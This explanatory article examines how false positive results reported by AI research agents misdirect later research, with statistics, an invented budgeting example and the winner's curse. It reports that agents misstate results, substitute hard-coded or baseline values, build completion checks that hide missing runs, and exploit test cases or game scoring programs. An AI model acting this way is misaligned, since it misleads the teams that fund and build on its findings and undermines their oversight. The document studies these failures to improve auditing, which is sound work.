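# How false positive results from research agents distort the choice of research direction

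## How a reported success steers later research

A research agent is an AI system that plans experiments, writes and runs the code for them, and reports the results with little human help. Most of these systems run on a large language model. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) defines them as systems that choose the next step, rather than a person, in at least one stage of the research. Some agents handle a single stage, such as proposing ideas, and others handle the whole process from idea to manuscript.

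A false positive is a reported success where the claimed effect is absent or far smaller than claimed, whatever the cause. When an agent reports one, the people who asked for the test may put more money into the tested idea and less into others, and they may not find the mistake for a long time.

The AI company Prime Intellect gives agents a typical research task. Each agent receives the training script for a small language model (124 million parameters) and tries to cut the number of training steps the model needs to reach a target validation loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text it has not trained on. GPT-5.5 reduced the number from 3,290 to 3,234, a saving of under 2 percent. Small gains like this add up, but chance can also produce gains of this size.

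An agent given such a task returns a claim (for example, that a change speeds up training), the size of the effect, the code, and a write-up. In *Into the Unknown*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked agents to write follow-ups to 15 scientific papers and required them to submit each new paper with its code and execution logs, which record what the code did when it ran.

*Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) points out that people decide whether to fund a direction, adopt a method or publish a result based on the numbers in an agent's report, often without ever seeing the code or logs. Other agents can also rely on reports without checking the logs. *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) describes a pipeline in which six AI modules passed work along through shared files. When the pipeline evaluated its experiments, it relied on report files from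 the execution stage instead of the raw logs, so it accepted the positive headline result and missed the underlying failure. A team that runs its own agent can keep the logs, but published systems often don't include them. Of the 24 systems that Ding and colleagues examined, 83 percent released code but only 38 percent released the random seeds or execution traces needed to reproduce a run.

### What a team does with the report

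A team uses a reported success to decide whether to continue with the method, scale it up to a larger model, combine it with other methods, or drop it. That choice also determines what happens to the team's other ideas, because they need the same people and computers. Follow-up work is the experiments and engineering that a team does because it believes an earlier result. A displaced alternative is a research direction that the team drops or delays because resources went to a reported success. A false positive becomes a false lead once people or agents begin to build on it.

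An error spreads differently depending on whether the team continues with a method, scales it up, combines it with others, or drops it. Continuing puts more resources into the same kind of work, and scaling up repeats the test with even more. The damage from combining is easy to miss. If the team leaves an ineffective method switched on in every later run, it becomes part of the baseline, and nobody has a reason to look at it again. A false report of failure does harm by leading the team to drop a direction. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, written by the researchers who ran the test, describes agents that proposed directions which expert reviewers found impressive, then quickly rejected them on the basis of low-quality or synthetic data.

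In *Open-Endedness Bench*, Shi, Ji and colleagues (2026) used agents' logs to compare what an agent concluded from each experiment with the result the benchmark had recorded. In the training-speed task above, one of their sources, the agents' conclusions steered later work. A later experiment modified or extended 91 percent of the results that the agents had read as improvements, against 20 percent of those they had read as no improvement. But only 16 percent of the claimed improvements had beaten the run's best result so far, and 194 of the 324 follow-up experiments (60 percent) built on a claimed improvement that was not real.

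Claims of success did not attract extra work on Chip-Bench, a set of hardware-design tasks in the same study. Agents built on 52 percent of the improvements they claimed and 60 percent of the results they had called no improvement. Claimed improvements were also about as likely to be real as results on which the agent gave no verdict (29 percent against 31 percent). The evidence that reported successes steer later work therefore comes from one other task, with at most eight runs, in which agents acted on their own verdicts. It does not show how a human team would react to the same reports, though a team that reads only the write-up has less information with which to question them.

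A false result can cost more than the task that produced it. The cost is small when somebody catches the error at once. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) traced cases in which a developer challenged a coding agent's claim and the agent then admitted the problem. Resolving the problem took on average 4.3 further turns from the user and about 13 minutes of recorded agent time. If nobody challenges a false claim, people keep spending money on it for as long as they believe it.

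### Three causes of a false positive

False positives come from chance and selection among many attempts, from faulty measurement, or from a report that does not match what the agent ran. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) lists failures of all three kinds, including noise or bugs that the agent mistakes for a breakthrough, conclusions drawn without a significance test, and claims that nobody can trace to code or logs.

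Chance can produce a false positive even when nobody makes a mistake. Two runs of the same training script end with slightly different losses, and Shi and colleagues found that on the training-speed task, rerunning one configuration changes the loss by more than most configuration changes do. An agent that tries forty settings and reports the best one will therefore nearly always have an apparent improvement to report. *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026), a record of 5,024 runs of small coding agents, includes three modified agents that led their screening tests. The paper describes the leader of such a screen as "ahead by selection". On new tasks, the three agents' gains were −0.35, −0.39 and +4.10 points, and even the largest did not pass the statistical test across code repositories.

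Agents can also select among analyses of the same data, without any new runs. In *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments*, Fa and Culjak (2026) gave two agents the same US health survey and opposite goals, and told both to use defensible methods. One found that people with more vitamin D had slightly fewer depressive symptoms (p = 0.0006, meaning that chance alone would rarely produce a link that strong). The other found no link (p = 0.855). They differed in choices such as whom to include and what to adjust for. Because the agents were told which answer to reach, the experiment shows how far defensible analyses of the same data can differ, but not how often agents exploit this unprompted. Some evidence on unprompted selection comes from InnovationEval, a test by the research organisation Epoch AI. According to a summary by Alfaqeeh and colleagues, agents in that test ran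 many near-identical training runs and submitted the best one per dataset, with little or no disclosure.

More runs do not help when the measurement is faulty, because wrong scoring code will produce the same gain every time. In one of Trehan and Chopra's attempts, the agent reported that it had validated its hypothesis and that its method matched the baseline (the standard method that the new one has to beat). The experiment had only a placeholder in place of a real reward signal, and an error of exactly zero should have revealed this. Their agents also went on to test a hypothesis when the baseline was performing 95 percent below its established benchmark, so poorly that almost any method would look good by comparison.

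Other reports do not match what the agent ran. Yang and colleagues give an example from ordinary software work, where the mechanism is the same. A user asked a coding agent to fix errors about missing database tables. The agent added code to create the tables and stated that this ensured they would exist. The user restarted the server and got the same errors. The new routine discarded every database command it was meant to execute, because each block of commands began with a comment. The agent had changed the code but had no evidence that the change worked.

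Mismatches between a research report and the work behind it are often less visible than that. Alfaqeeh and colleagues labelled numerical claims in agent-written papers by hand and found that about four in five of the unsupported numbers did exist in the agent's own files, but belonged to a different experiment, metric or run. In another of Trehan and Chopra's attempts, training was slow, and the agent rewrote the script to use a simpler, more familiar method than the planned one. If that run had shown a gain, the planned method would have received the credit, though nobody had tested it. *AgentSWE* (2026) describes a case in which GPT-5.6 Sol reported that its final program produced the required output on both development cases, although the file it delivered differed from every version it had run.

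*AgentSWE* also suggests that such errors tend to overstate success. All nine unsupported reports it found were claims of completion, while the record contradicted none of the 21 reports of partial completion or failure. These numbers are small, but they suggest that reported successes should be checked first.

How often this happens depends on the agent, the task and the judge. Yang and colleagues found at least one unfaithful claim in 37 percent of 435 coding reports, while 114 of the 135 submissions in Lee and colleagues' benchmark failed an integrity check.

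A false positive can misdirect later research even when the agent that reported it was honest. Alfaqeeh and colleagues separate fabrication, which they treat as a question of intent, from misattribution, which they treat as poor record-keeping, and they are right that the remedies differ. But a team that builds on a false result spends the same weeks on the same follow-up work whether the result came from a lucky run, a broken metric or a lie.

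Honest agents can still mislead later research, because they can report faithfully on an experiment that was never a fair test. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) gave agents the central questions of unpublished conference papers, and the researchers then read the model calls and the code. They found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented experiments. If anything, the agents gave up marketable claims in favour of negative results. Yet one of the expert reviewers, quoted in R&D World's *AI agents with $3,000 budget flunk open-ended AI research assignment*, thought the results were clearly "a result of post hoc choices", meaning choices the agent made after seeing the data.

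### Five terms

The *prior* is the probability that an idea works, judged before the experiment. If three of a lab's last twenty similar ideas held up, its prior for the next one might be about 15 percent.

*Power* is the probability that an experiment shows a success when the idea works. It depends on the size of the effect, the noise and the number of runs. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) found that experiments on coding agents needed about 21 runs of each version to detect one model upgrade, and roughly 39 to 113 to tell apart different agents on the same model. An experiment with two or three runs would usually miss differences that small.

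The *false positive rate* is the probability that an experiment shows a success when the idea does not work. It differs from the share of reported successes that are false. On the training-speed task, 84 percent of claimed improvements were not real, but even a modest false positive rate can produce a share that high when hardly any of the ideas work. The familiar 5 percent threshold in statistics covers only false positives that arise by chance in a single planned test. Broken scoring code and wrong write-ups add more.

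A *check* is any test of a reported result that the team does before relying on it, such as a rerun, a code audit or a replication. The right check depends on the suspected cause of the error. Fresh runs reveal a result that was due to luck, reading the scoring code reveals a faulty measurement, and tracing a number back to its run reveals a reporting error.

*Detection delay* is the time from when a team starts to believe a false positive to when it recognises that the result is false. For the user with the missing tables, the delay lasted until the next restart. False research results seldom produce an error message, so the delay can be much longer.

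### An invented example

In this invented example, a team has ten weeks and five candidate training methods, A to E. It pays $500 for a research agent to test method A, and the agent reports a gain. If the team believes the report, follow-up work on A costs $2,000 a week at first and more later. If the gain is real, A is worth $60,000 net.

The $500 is fairly close to real prices. R&D World reports that the two agents with the unpublished conference questions spent $1,130 and $1,235 of their $3,000 model-use budgets, plus credits for computing hardware, and each was producing a whole paper.

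In a five-day week, the follow-up work overtakes the price of the test on the second day. Meanwhile methods B to E wait, and with only ten weeks some of them may never get a turn. On the other hand, $60,000 is 120 times what the test cost, so a team that shrugs off every report from its agent could lose far more than it saves. To decide what to do about A, it has to answer these questions, roughly in this order:

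1. How likely is it that the report is false?
2. If A does work, how much of the reported gain is left after allowing for the way the agent picked it?
3. What would it cost to believe the report if it is false, including the lost time on B to E?
4. How long would the error last before somebody noticed?
5. How much is it worth paying to check A first?
6. How strict should the check be, given that a strict one will sometimes reject a method that works?
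7. If the team goes ahead, how can it commit in stages, so that it can still back out?
8. Could this particular mistake cost so much more than usual that the average is a poor guide?

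## Estimating how likely a reported success is false

The team in the example has a report that method A works and needs the probability that the report is true. The team can make a first estimate from the prior, the power and the false positive rate.

### When chance is the only source of error

Suppose agents test 1,000 ideas like method A, and 10 percent of them work. At 80 percent power, the experiments show a success for 80 of the 100 ideas that work. At a false positive rate of 5 percent, they also show a success for 45 of the 900 that don't. The team receives 125 reports of success that look alike, and 45 of them, or 36 percent, are false.

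Statisticians call this share the positive predictive value:

positive predictive value = (prior × power) ÷ (prior × power + (1 − prior) × false positive rate)

For method A, the share of reported successes that are real is 0.08 ÷ (0.08 + 0.045) = 0.64. The other 36 percent are false, even though the false positive rate is only 5 percent, because ideas that do not work outnumber those that do by nine to one.

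### Failures reported as successes

So far the calculation assumes that the agent reports what a correct analysis would have shown. The epidemiologist John Ioannidis dropped that assumption in *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False* (2005) by adding a bias term, u. This is the share of would-be failures that researchers report as successes, where a would-be failure is an experiment that would not have shown a success if run as planned and analysed correctly. For a research agent, u covers false successes caused by broken scoring code, a simulated number in place of a measured one, or a baseline's result printed in the new method's row. The false positive rate then covers only false successes that arise by chance in a properly run test.

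The same 1,000 ideas give different counts if u is 20 percent. Of the 100 that work, 20 had failed experiments, and the agent reports 4 of those as successes, which happens to be correct. Of the 900 that do not work, 855 had failed experiments, and the agent reports 171 of those as successes. The team now receives 300 reports of success, of which 84 are true, so the probability that method A works falls from 64 to 28 percent.

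In the formula, power becomes power + u × (1 − power), and the false positive rate becomes false positive rate + u × (1 − false positive rate). In the example, these are 84 percent and 24 percent.

Odds make it easier to see what u does. Before the test, the odds that method A works are 1 to 9. A reported success multiplies those odds by the chance of such a report if the method works, divided by the chance of one if it doesn't. Without bias the multiplier is 0.80 ÷ 0.05 = 16, and with u at 20 percent it is 0.84 ÷ 0.24 = 3.5. The multiplier can never exceed 1 ÷ u, however good the experiment is. With u at 20 percent the limit is 5, so even with perfect power and no false positives from chance, method A's probability of working would reach only 36 percent. If u were 100 percent, the agent would report success whatever happened, and the team would spend the $500 without learning anything about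 whether method A works.

### Which input matters most

The table starts from the 28 percent case and changes one input at a time.

| Input | Starting value | Probability that A works if the input is halved | Probability if it is doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior | 10% | 16% | 47% |
| u | 20% | 39% | 19% |
| Power | 80% | 19% | 32% (power can only rise to 100%) |
| False positive rate | 5% | 30% | 25% |

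The prior affects the answer most, followed by u. Power matters mainly when it is low. The false positive rate has little effect here. With u at 20 percent, cutting that rate from 5 to 1 percent raises the probability that method A works from 28 to 31 percent. If u were zero, the same cut would raise it from 64 to 90 percent. A stricter significance test is therefore the wrong response to false reports, unless the team has reason to think u is small. Method A would be more likely than not to work only if u were below about 4 percent.

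The prior is also hard to estimate precisely. For a lab with three successes in twenty similar ideas, the 95 percent confidence interval (roughly, the range of true rates that fit the data) runs from 3 to 38 percent. With u at 20 percent, the probability that a reported success is true then ranges from 10 to 68 percent. The count also has to come from ideas that somebody checked, because false positives among the agents' unchecked successes would inflate the prior.

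### How often agents misreport their work

Several groups have measured how often an agent's paper disagrees with the agent's code and logs, but none of the studies below measured u for research agents.

Lee and colleagues took their 15 research directions from ten scientists, most of whom had ties to US Department of Energy laboratories. Each scientist proposed unpublished follow-up work to one of their own papers and edited a list of conditions that a trustworthy submission must meet. GPT-6 Astra then judged every submission four times, and a submission failed if it broke any condition.

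In *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave three general-purpose coding agents 13 computer science topics, with three attempts at each, and let them do everything from coming up with the idea to writing the paper. For the final inspection, two of the researchers compared each of the 117 papers with its code and results.

A third approach checks each claim in a paper separately. In *FABSCORE*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues used a coding agent to extract every numerical result and figure label from 144 AI-generated papers, read the code behind each one, and run it when reading was not enough. The papers came from three automated research systems and from Agents4Science, a 2025 conference for papers with an AI as main author. *FABSCORE* counts any mismatch between a paper and its code or output as a fabrication, whatever the cause.

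| Study | Agent or source | Papers | Share with at least one defect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | GPT-6 Astra | 15 | 27% |
| | GPT-5.6 Sol | 15 | 60% |
| | Claude Opus 5.5 | 15 | 73% |
| | Six other agents | 90 | 100% |
| Zhang and colleagues | Codex with GPT-5.4 | 39 | 5% |
| | Claude Code with Opus 4.6 | 39 | 31% |
| | Kimi Code with K2.5 | 39 | 77% |
| Chen and colleagues | FARS (2026) | 30 | 10% |
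| | AI Scientist (2024) | 30 | 43% |
| | MLR-Agent (2025) | 30 | 50% |
| | Agents4Science, accepted papers | 27 | 59% |
| | Agents4Science, rejected papers | 27 | 81% |

Another high figure comes from MLR-Bench (2025), a set of 201 open-ended tasks drawn from machine learning workshops. According to Alfaqeeh and colleagues, its creators found fabricated or invalidated results in about 80 percent of the cases they inspected. Yet Chen and colleagues found fabrications in only half of the papers by MLR-Agent, which comes from the same project. Because the samples and definitions differ, neither number should be quoted as the rate for research agents.

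The broadest definition gives the highest rate. In *RIDAR*, Siow, Xin and colleagues (2026) ran six combinations of model and agent software on 50 research tasks. They searched the full record of each run, as well as the finished report, for 14 kinds of violation, including misused citations and inflated claims of novelty. They found 3,964 violations, with at least one in 299 of the 300 runs. If nearly every run has a violation, a team that finds one in a particular run learns almost nothing about whether to believe that run's result.

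Knowing what the defects are helps more. Alfaqeeh and colleagues took the judgments that Lee and colleagues had released and sorted them by condition. Checks of whether the code matched the paper failed 52 percent of the time, while checks for hard-coded values failed 1 percent of the time. According to the judge's notes, one paper claimed 400 rounds of training when the logs showed 320, and another claimed ten random seeds when the agent had run nine. Of the 256 numbers that the researchers labelled by hand, 211 were results rather than settings. They traced 158 of the 211 to the right source, 47 belonged to something else, and 6 had no source in the files. These counts make the papers look better than they are, because the sample deliberately included extra numbers that an automated checker had already certified. After the researchers corrected for this, about 69 percent of the numbers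 in the final test sample were traceable.

Chen and colleagues verified half of the 6,978 claims they checked, classed 21 percent as fabrications, and could not settle the rest. In most of the fabrications, the code ran a different experiment from the one in the paper, and in 45 percent of those cases a simulated or hard-coded value replaced part of the experiment.

Some of these defects would overturn a paper's main result. One Agents4Science submission reported a success rate of 85.5 percent for its method, but the evaluation script had added random noise to a fixed value of 0.85. A FARS paper reported a difference of about 10 percentage points, but its results file recorded 2.2. Alfaqeeh and colleagues describe a paper that reported the baseline's score of 0.9992 as the proposed method's.

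Misuse of test data can have the same effect, since a method tuned on the test items may score well only on those items. Siow and colleagues took ten of their tasks from MLE-Bench, a collection of data-science competitions. In 88 percent of the runs on those tasks, the agent exploited the test cases or gamed the scoring program.

The closest figure to a direct count of false headline claims comes from Lee and colleagues, whose judge found misleading comparisons or conclusions in 21 of 135 submissions (16 percent). The judge also found 90 submissions where the paper did not match its code.

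### Tests with a known answer

Measuring u properly requires knowing what each experiment should have shown. Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) came closest to this in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*. They tested two research systems, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, on an invented puzzle in which a hidden rule accepts or rejects sequences of coloured shapes. Because the puzzle was new, it could not have appeared in the systems' training data.

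In one test, the researchers randomly flipped the labels on 20 or 30 percent of the test items to check whether the systems had peeked at them. A method that has learned the true rule will then score about 80 or 70 percent, and a score well above that would suggest peeking. Neither system peeked, but both sometimes generated their own data, or used only part of the data they had received, without mentioning it in their papers.

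In another test, the systems had to choose 4 of 20 datasets whose difficulty the researchers had concealed. They tended to pick datasets with strong published scores, or the first few on the list. If they had been trying to make their own methods look good, they would have picked the datasets on which those methods did well. The researchers also found no deliberate misuse of metrics, although the order in which the task listed the metrics could affect the systems' choice.

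The clearest bias was in the choice of which experiment to report. Both systems ranked their experiments with a score that included test results, and they favoured strong test results even when training or validation results were weak. This is a form of picking the best of many tries, which needs its own correction. A system's design can therefore inflate its reported successes even if it states every number correctly.

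*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* provides some evidence on the other side, having found no significant reward hacking in its two agent-written papers. It defines reward hacking as winning a high score from the paper's judge with a marketable but unsupported result, which is closer to u than a count of defects is. But finding no cases in two papers is statistically compatible with a true rate as high as 84 percent.

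### Why none of these rates is u

Most of the rates are per paper, and a paper contains many numbers. Alfaqeeh and colleagues ran their automated checker on 99 submissions, which contained 14,577 numerical claims, about 147 each. If every number had an independent 1 percent chance of being wrong, 77 percent of such papers would contain at least one wrong number. An agent could therefore fail most paper-level checks and still get nearly all of its headline results right.

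A paper can also have a defect that does not make its main result false. Lee and colleagues describe a case in which Claude Fable 5 planned a set of experiments but left four of them out of the launch script. It built its completion check from the same script, so the check reported 41 of 41 runs complete. The paper lacked evidence it should have had, but that does not make the result from the other 41 runs false.

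Some papers with defects do not report a success. In another run, GPT-5.6 Sol's method beat the baseline on one split of the data but lost to it when fitted to the full dataset, and it did worse on all three new materials. The agent reported these shortfalls in the paper. A wrong number in such a paper would count as a defect, but it would not lead a team to choose a research direction based on a false success.

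These three points suggest that u is lower than the defect rates, but it could also be higher, because a number that traces perfectly to its run can still come from a faulty experiment. Alfaqeeh and colleagues explicitly acknowledge this limit of tracing. For example, the placeholder reward signal that Trehan and Chopra found would have passed a check that only compared the paper with the results file.

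How often agents report false successes also depends on the test conditions. Lee and colleagues chose open problems, and no submission met the scientists' standard on any of them. Agents fail more often on such problems than on routine tuning, so they have more failures to misreport. Siow and colleagues let agents access the test files but told them not to use the files to develop a method, to see which agents would disobey. A team that keeps its test files where agents cannot access them should see less of this misuse.

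The rates also depend on the judge. When Alfaqeeh and colleagues gave 30 of the submissions to a second AI judge with the same instructions, it passed 12, while the original judge had passed 6. The rates also go out of date as models change. None of Claude Opus 5's 15 papers passed the integrity check, while 4 of Opus 5.5's did. The AI Scientist papers in the table come from models such as GPT-4o, which researchers are now unlikely to choose for this work.

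If a team ignored all this and used the extremes from Zhang and colleagues as values of u, method A would have a 48 percent chance of working at the 5 percent rate and a 12 percent chance at the 77 percent rate. The team would learn little from a report by the agent with the 77 percent rate, since the prior was already 10 percent.

Their results also show that having few mismatches is not enough. Codex had the fewest, but the researchers judged 41 percent of its papers underpowered, for example because they used only one small dataset or a single random seed. The figure for Claude Code was 26 percent. An agent with a u of 5 percent but a power of only 40 percent would leave method A at 33 percent instead of 48.

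### Estimating u from thirty reports

A team can estimate u for its own agents and kind of task. It needs the logs, a record of what each experiment was supposed to test, and some time from an experienced person.

1. List every experiment that the agents finished in a recent period, including the ones they reported as failures. Take the list from the computing records, since an agent's summary may leave runs out.
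2. Draw 30 experiments at random. If the team picks the suspicious ones, the estimate will be too high.
3. Before opening each report, write down what would have counted as a success under the original plan: which metric, which baseline, how large a gain.
4. Have somebody who has not seen the agent's conclusion work from the code and logs. This person confirms that the planned method and baseline both ran, reads the scoring code, and recomputes the main number.
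5. Record whether the experiment was a success, a failure or impossible to settle, and only then compare that with the agent's report.

The fourth step is slow, but reading the write-up alone is a poor substitute. Luo and colleagues had a language model look for planted flaws. It was right 51 percent of the time, about chance, when it had only the paper, and 74 percent of the time when it also had the logs and code.

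Suppose the agents reported 10 of the 30 experiments as successes and 20 as failures. The auditor confirms all 20 failures but only 5 of the successes. So 25 experiments should have failed, and the agents reported 5 of them as successes, which gives an estimate for u of 5 ÷ 25 = 20 percent. The denominator excludes the 5 confirmed successes because u concerns only experiments that should have failed.

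The estimate of u is rough, with an exact 95 percent confidence interval (the Clopper–Pearson interval) of 7 to 41 percent. If u were at the lower end, 5 or more false reports in 25 would occur only 2.5 percent of the time, and if it were at the upper end, 5 or fewer would be equally rare. Over this range, with the other inputs unchanged, the probability that method A works is between 18 and 44 percent.

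The team can get a narrower range from the same amount of work by auditing only reported successes. Suppose the agents have finished 300 experiments and reported 100 as successes. The auditor checks 30 of those 100 and finds that 15 are false. If half of all 100 are false, 50 experiments that should have been reported as failures were reported as successes. Adding the 200 reported failures gives 250 experiments that should have been reported as failures, so u is 50 ÷ 250, again 20 percent. The interval for 15 out of 30 runs from 31 to 69 percent, which puts u between 31 ÷ 231, or about 13 percent, and 69 ÷ 269, or about 26 percent. Method A then has between a 24 and a 34 percent chance of working.

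This shortcut assumes that the agents' reports of failure are correct. If some of those experiments actually succeeded, fewer experiments failed than the team thinks, and the true u is higher. Auditing a few reported failures as well is a sensible precaution, and it may reveal a method that the team should not have dropped.

Thirty audits are too few to show that an agent is reliable. Even if the auditor had found no false reports among 25 would-be failures, u could still be as high as 14 percent, and the chance that method A works could be as low as 34 percent. Method A is more likely than not to work only if u is below 4 percent. To bring the upper end of the interval below that threshold, the auditor would have to check 87 would-be failures and find no false reports.

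Some experiments cannot be settled because a log is missing or the code no longer runs. Counting them all as false would be wrong, since most of the numbers that Alfaqeeh and colleagues' automated checker could not certify turned out to be traceable when a person checked. The simplest approach is to calculate u twice, counting the unsettled successes first as true and then as false. If 2 of the 5 rejected successes in the first audit were unsettled rather than false, u would be 3 ÷ 23, or 13 percent, with those 2 counted as true and 20 percent with them counted as false.

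An audit of existing logs also won't catch a false positive that arose by chance from correct code and was reported accurately, so the 5 percent false positive rate stays in the formula. The team should decide in advance how to treat a result that the agent picked from many undisclosed tries. If the auditor rejects such results, u already includes them, and a later correction for the same selection would discount them twice.

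The estimate applies only to one agent, one model version and one kind of task. When the model changes, the team should start a separate count, because successive models differed widely in the tests by Lee and colleagues. For method A, u is 20 percent in both invented audits, so the team's working estimate is a 28 percent chance that the method works.

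## Correcting a gain that was picked as the best of many

The 28 percent estimate for method A assumes that the agent ran one planned test. Suppose instead that it tried 16 versions of method A and reported the one with the highest score. Even if the agent states every number correctly and discloses all 16 tries, the reported gain is probably too large.

Each version's score reflects both its true effect and luck, such as a favourable random seed or test items that happen to suit it. The version with the highest score is probably somewhat better than the others, but probably also luckier, because choosing the highest score favours both. The luck does not carry over to a new test, so the score tends to fall. Statisticians call the upward bias in the original score the winner's curse.

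Picking the best also makes a false success more likely. If none of the 16 versions works and each has an independent 5 percent chance of passing the test, the chance that at least one passes is 56 percent. With that false positive rate and u at 20 percent, method A would have only a 15 percent chance of working, even with perfect power. To get back to a single planned test, the team can use the 16 tries only to choose a version, then test that version once on fresh data.

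### How much of the lead is real

The answer depends on two quantities: s, the spread (standard deviation) of the true effects among the versions, and e, the spread of the measurement errors. If effects and errors are independent and roughly follow a normal distribution, then on average

share of the winner's lead that is real = s² ÷ (s² + e²)

The lead is the winner's measured score minus the average measured score of all versions. Animal breeders have long used this formula to predict how much of a selected parent's advantage its offspring will inherit. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) applies it to AI systems that change themselves and keep the changes that score better.

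Suppose s is 1 point and e is 3 points. The measured scores then have a spread of √(1 + 9), or about 3.16 points. The highest of 16 draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean, so the winner's measured lead is about 5.6 points. A tenth of that lead, about 0.56 points, is real.

| Versions tried | Error e | Measured lead | Real lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 points | 3.3 | 0.33 |
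| 16 | 3 points | 5.6 | 0.56 |
| 100 | 3 points | 7.9 | 0.79 |
| 16 | 1 point (nine times the test items) | 2.5 | 1.25 |
| 4 | 1.5 points (four times the test items) | 1.9 | 0.57 |

Trying more versions finds better ones, but with an error of 3 points, it adds nine points of luck to the reported lead for every point of real improvement. More precise measurement makes the reported lead smaller and the real lead larger. The last row takes as much scoring as 16 versions at the original precision, because it has a quarter as many versions, each scored on four times as many items. The version picked is equally good, and its lead is overstated by 1.3 points instead of 5.

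The corrected estimate of the winner's gain over the baseline is the average version's gain over the baseline plus the real share of the winner's lead over the average version. If the average version is 1 point worse than the baseline, the agent will report a gain of about 4.6 points for a winner that is probably 0.44 points worse than what the team already has. The $60,000 that method A is worth if it works should be based on this corrected gain.

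The formula does not remove error that all the versions share. If the baseline had an unlucky run, every version looks better than it should, and so does their average. In Hu and Tang's experiments, this shared error made up about half of the error variance in a comparison with the current version. A team can reduce it by running the baseline more often than any single version.

Even a single try can mislead if the team hears only about gains. A version that is truly 3 points worse than the baseline, measured with an error of 3 points, will show a gain about 16 percent of the time. When it does, the measured gain will be about 4.6 points too high on average.

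To estimate e, the team can score one version several times with new seeds and new test items. To estimate s², it can subtract e² from the variance of the scores across all versions. The result is rough. When Hu and Tang estimated the real share from a single run with 16 test items, the estimates varied by 0.12 to 0.21 from case to case, more than the whole share in the example above.

### Searches that build on their own winners

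Research agents often test one change at a time rather than scoring 16 versions side by side. They keep a change if the score rises and make the next change to the result. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (2026) calculates what happens in this loop if no change makes any difference. The second score has a one in two chance of being the highest so far, the third a one in three chance, and so on. On average, the loop accepts 2.9 of the first 25 useless changes and 6.5 of the first 1,000. With an error of 3 points, 99 useless changes would produce an apparent gain of about 7.5 points, while an independent test would show no gain on average.

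Hu and Tang measured this in loops where a language model rewrites its own instructions. In each round, the model received its current instruction and four of its mistakes, and wrote four new versions. The loop scored these on a selection set, which was the same in every round, and adopted the best one if it beat the current instruction. Hu and Tang also scored instructions on a held-out set of 600 items that the loop never used for choosing. The tasks were sorting questions by the kind of answer they call for (TREC), sorting bank customers' messages by topic (Banking77), and solving school maths problems (GSM8K).

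After an exploratory study, they wrote down the design and five hypotheses of a second study before its first run. They used a new held-out set and eight new random seeds for each condition. They now drew the mistakes shown to the model from a separate pool, so that a larger selection set would improve only the scoring. The plan covered four combinations of task and model, using versions of Qwen2.5 with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. They departed from strict practice in one respect, writing the analysis script ten minutes after the launch, when 16 of the 336 runs had finished.

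With 16 selection items, the final instruction scored 13 to 20 points higher on the selection set than on the held-out set. With 256 items, the gap was 1 to 5 points. These gaps only approximate how much the selection set overstated the gain, because the starting instruction may also have scored too high or too low on that set by chance. On Banking77, the loops with 16 items raised selection scores by 12.5 points, but held-out accuracy ended 0.6 points below where it began, which is within the noise.

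A larger selection set sometimes led to a better instruction as well as a more accurate score. On TREC, going from 16 to 256 items raised the held-out gain from 13.7 to 24.2 points for the smaller model and from 14.0 to 20.4 for the larger one. On GSM8K, the larger set made no clear difference, and no condition gained more than 3.1 points.

The winner's curse was strong here because good rewrites were rare. In the runs where Hu and Tang scored every candidate on the held-out set, only 4 to 39 percent of the rewrites after the first round were improvements. With 16 items, 1 to 51 percent of the winner's lead over the other rewrites was real, depending on the model and task.

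The formula was fairly accurate on average. For changes that the loops accepted in the first round, using 16 items, it predicted that the gains would be overstated by 9.0 points, and the actual overstatement was 9.1. It was less reliable for single combinations of task and model. On Banking77, it predicted an overstatement of 7.0 points, but the actual figure was 12.9.

### How a lucky winner blocks later ideas

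In later rounds, a new candidate has to beat a current version whose score is partly luck. Hu and Tang call this possible effect lock-in. Suppose the winner of the 16 versions has 5 points of luck in its score, and a new version is truly 1 point better. If the agent scores the new version on the same items, and its luck is independent of the winner's, the new version will score higher only about 9 percent of the time. If the agent scored both on fresh items, the better version would win 59 percent of the time.

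Lock-in also keeps out bad changes. A new version that is 1 point worse would win about 2 percent of the time on the old items and 41 percent on fresh ones. When most changes are harmful, this protection can outweigh the missed improvements. In one exploratory test with three seeds, Hu and Tang drew a new selection set for every round. The loops accepted 33 changes instead of 16 and ended with a smaller gain, 14.4 points instead of 21.3.

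Hu and Tang's data are consistent with lock-in but do not prove it. With 16 items, changes that replaced an already selected instruction overstated their gains by 5.2 points, compared with the 9.7 points the model would predict for fresh items. But Hu and Tang did not isolate the cause of this difference. They also could not tell whether the loops had rejected many real improvements, because most of the late candidates that looked better on the held-out set did so by an amount within its error. When a team is choosing between methods, an early lucky result for method A may set a score that methods B to E cannot beat, even if one of them is better.

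### The same bias in widely used optimisers

Hu and Tang then tested two existing tools that search for better prompts. GEPA rewrites an instruction based on its failures and returns the candidate that scores best on a validation set. MIPROv2 proposes a fixed pool of instructions and searches among them. In both tests, Qwen3.5-4B did the tasks and the larger Qwen3.8-27B wrote the proposals. Hu and Tang also reran their own loop with Qwen3.5-4B, this time starting from an instruction that was already good. The table compares the gain, in points, on the items used for selection with the gain on the held-out set.

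| Search | Task | Reported gain, 16 items | Held-out gain, 16 items | Reported gain, 256 items | Held-out gain, 256 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GEPA, simple start | TREC | 38.8 | 19.2 | 15.9 | 18.9 |
| | Banking77 | 18.8 | 1.2 | 2.9 | 1.2 |
| GEPA, good start | TREC | 25.0 | 1.6 | 3.0 | 0.8 |
| | Banking77 | 25.0 | 4.1 | 3.7 | 1.9 |
| MIPROv2 | TREC | 11.2 | 5.8 | 12.1 | 11.4 |
| | Banking77 | 5.0 | −1.6 | 2.5 | 0.1 |
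| Own loop, good start | TREC | 14.8 | −1.5 | 6.0 | 4.6 |
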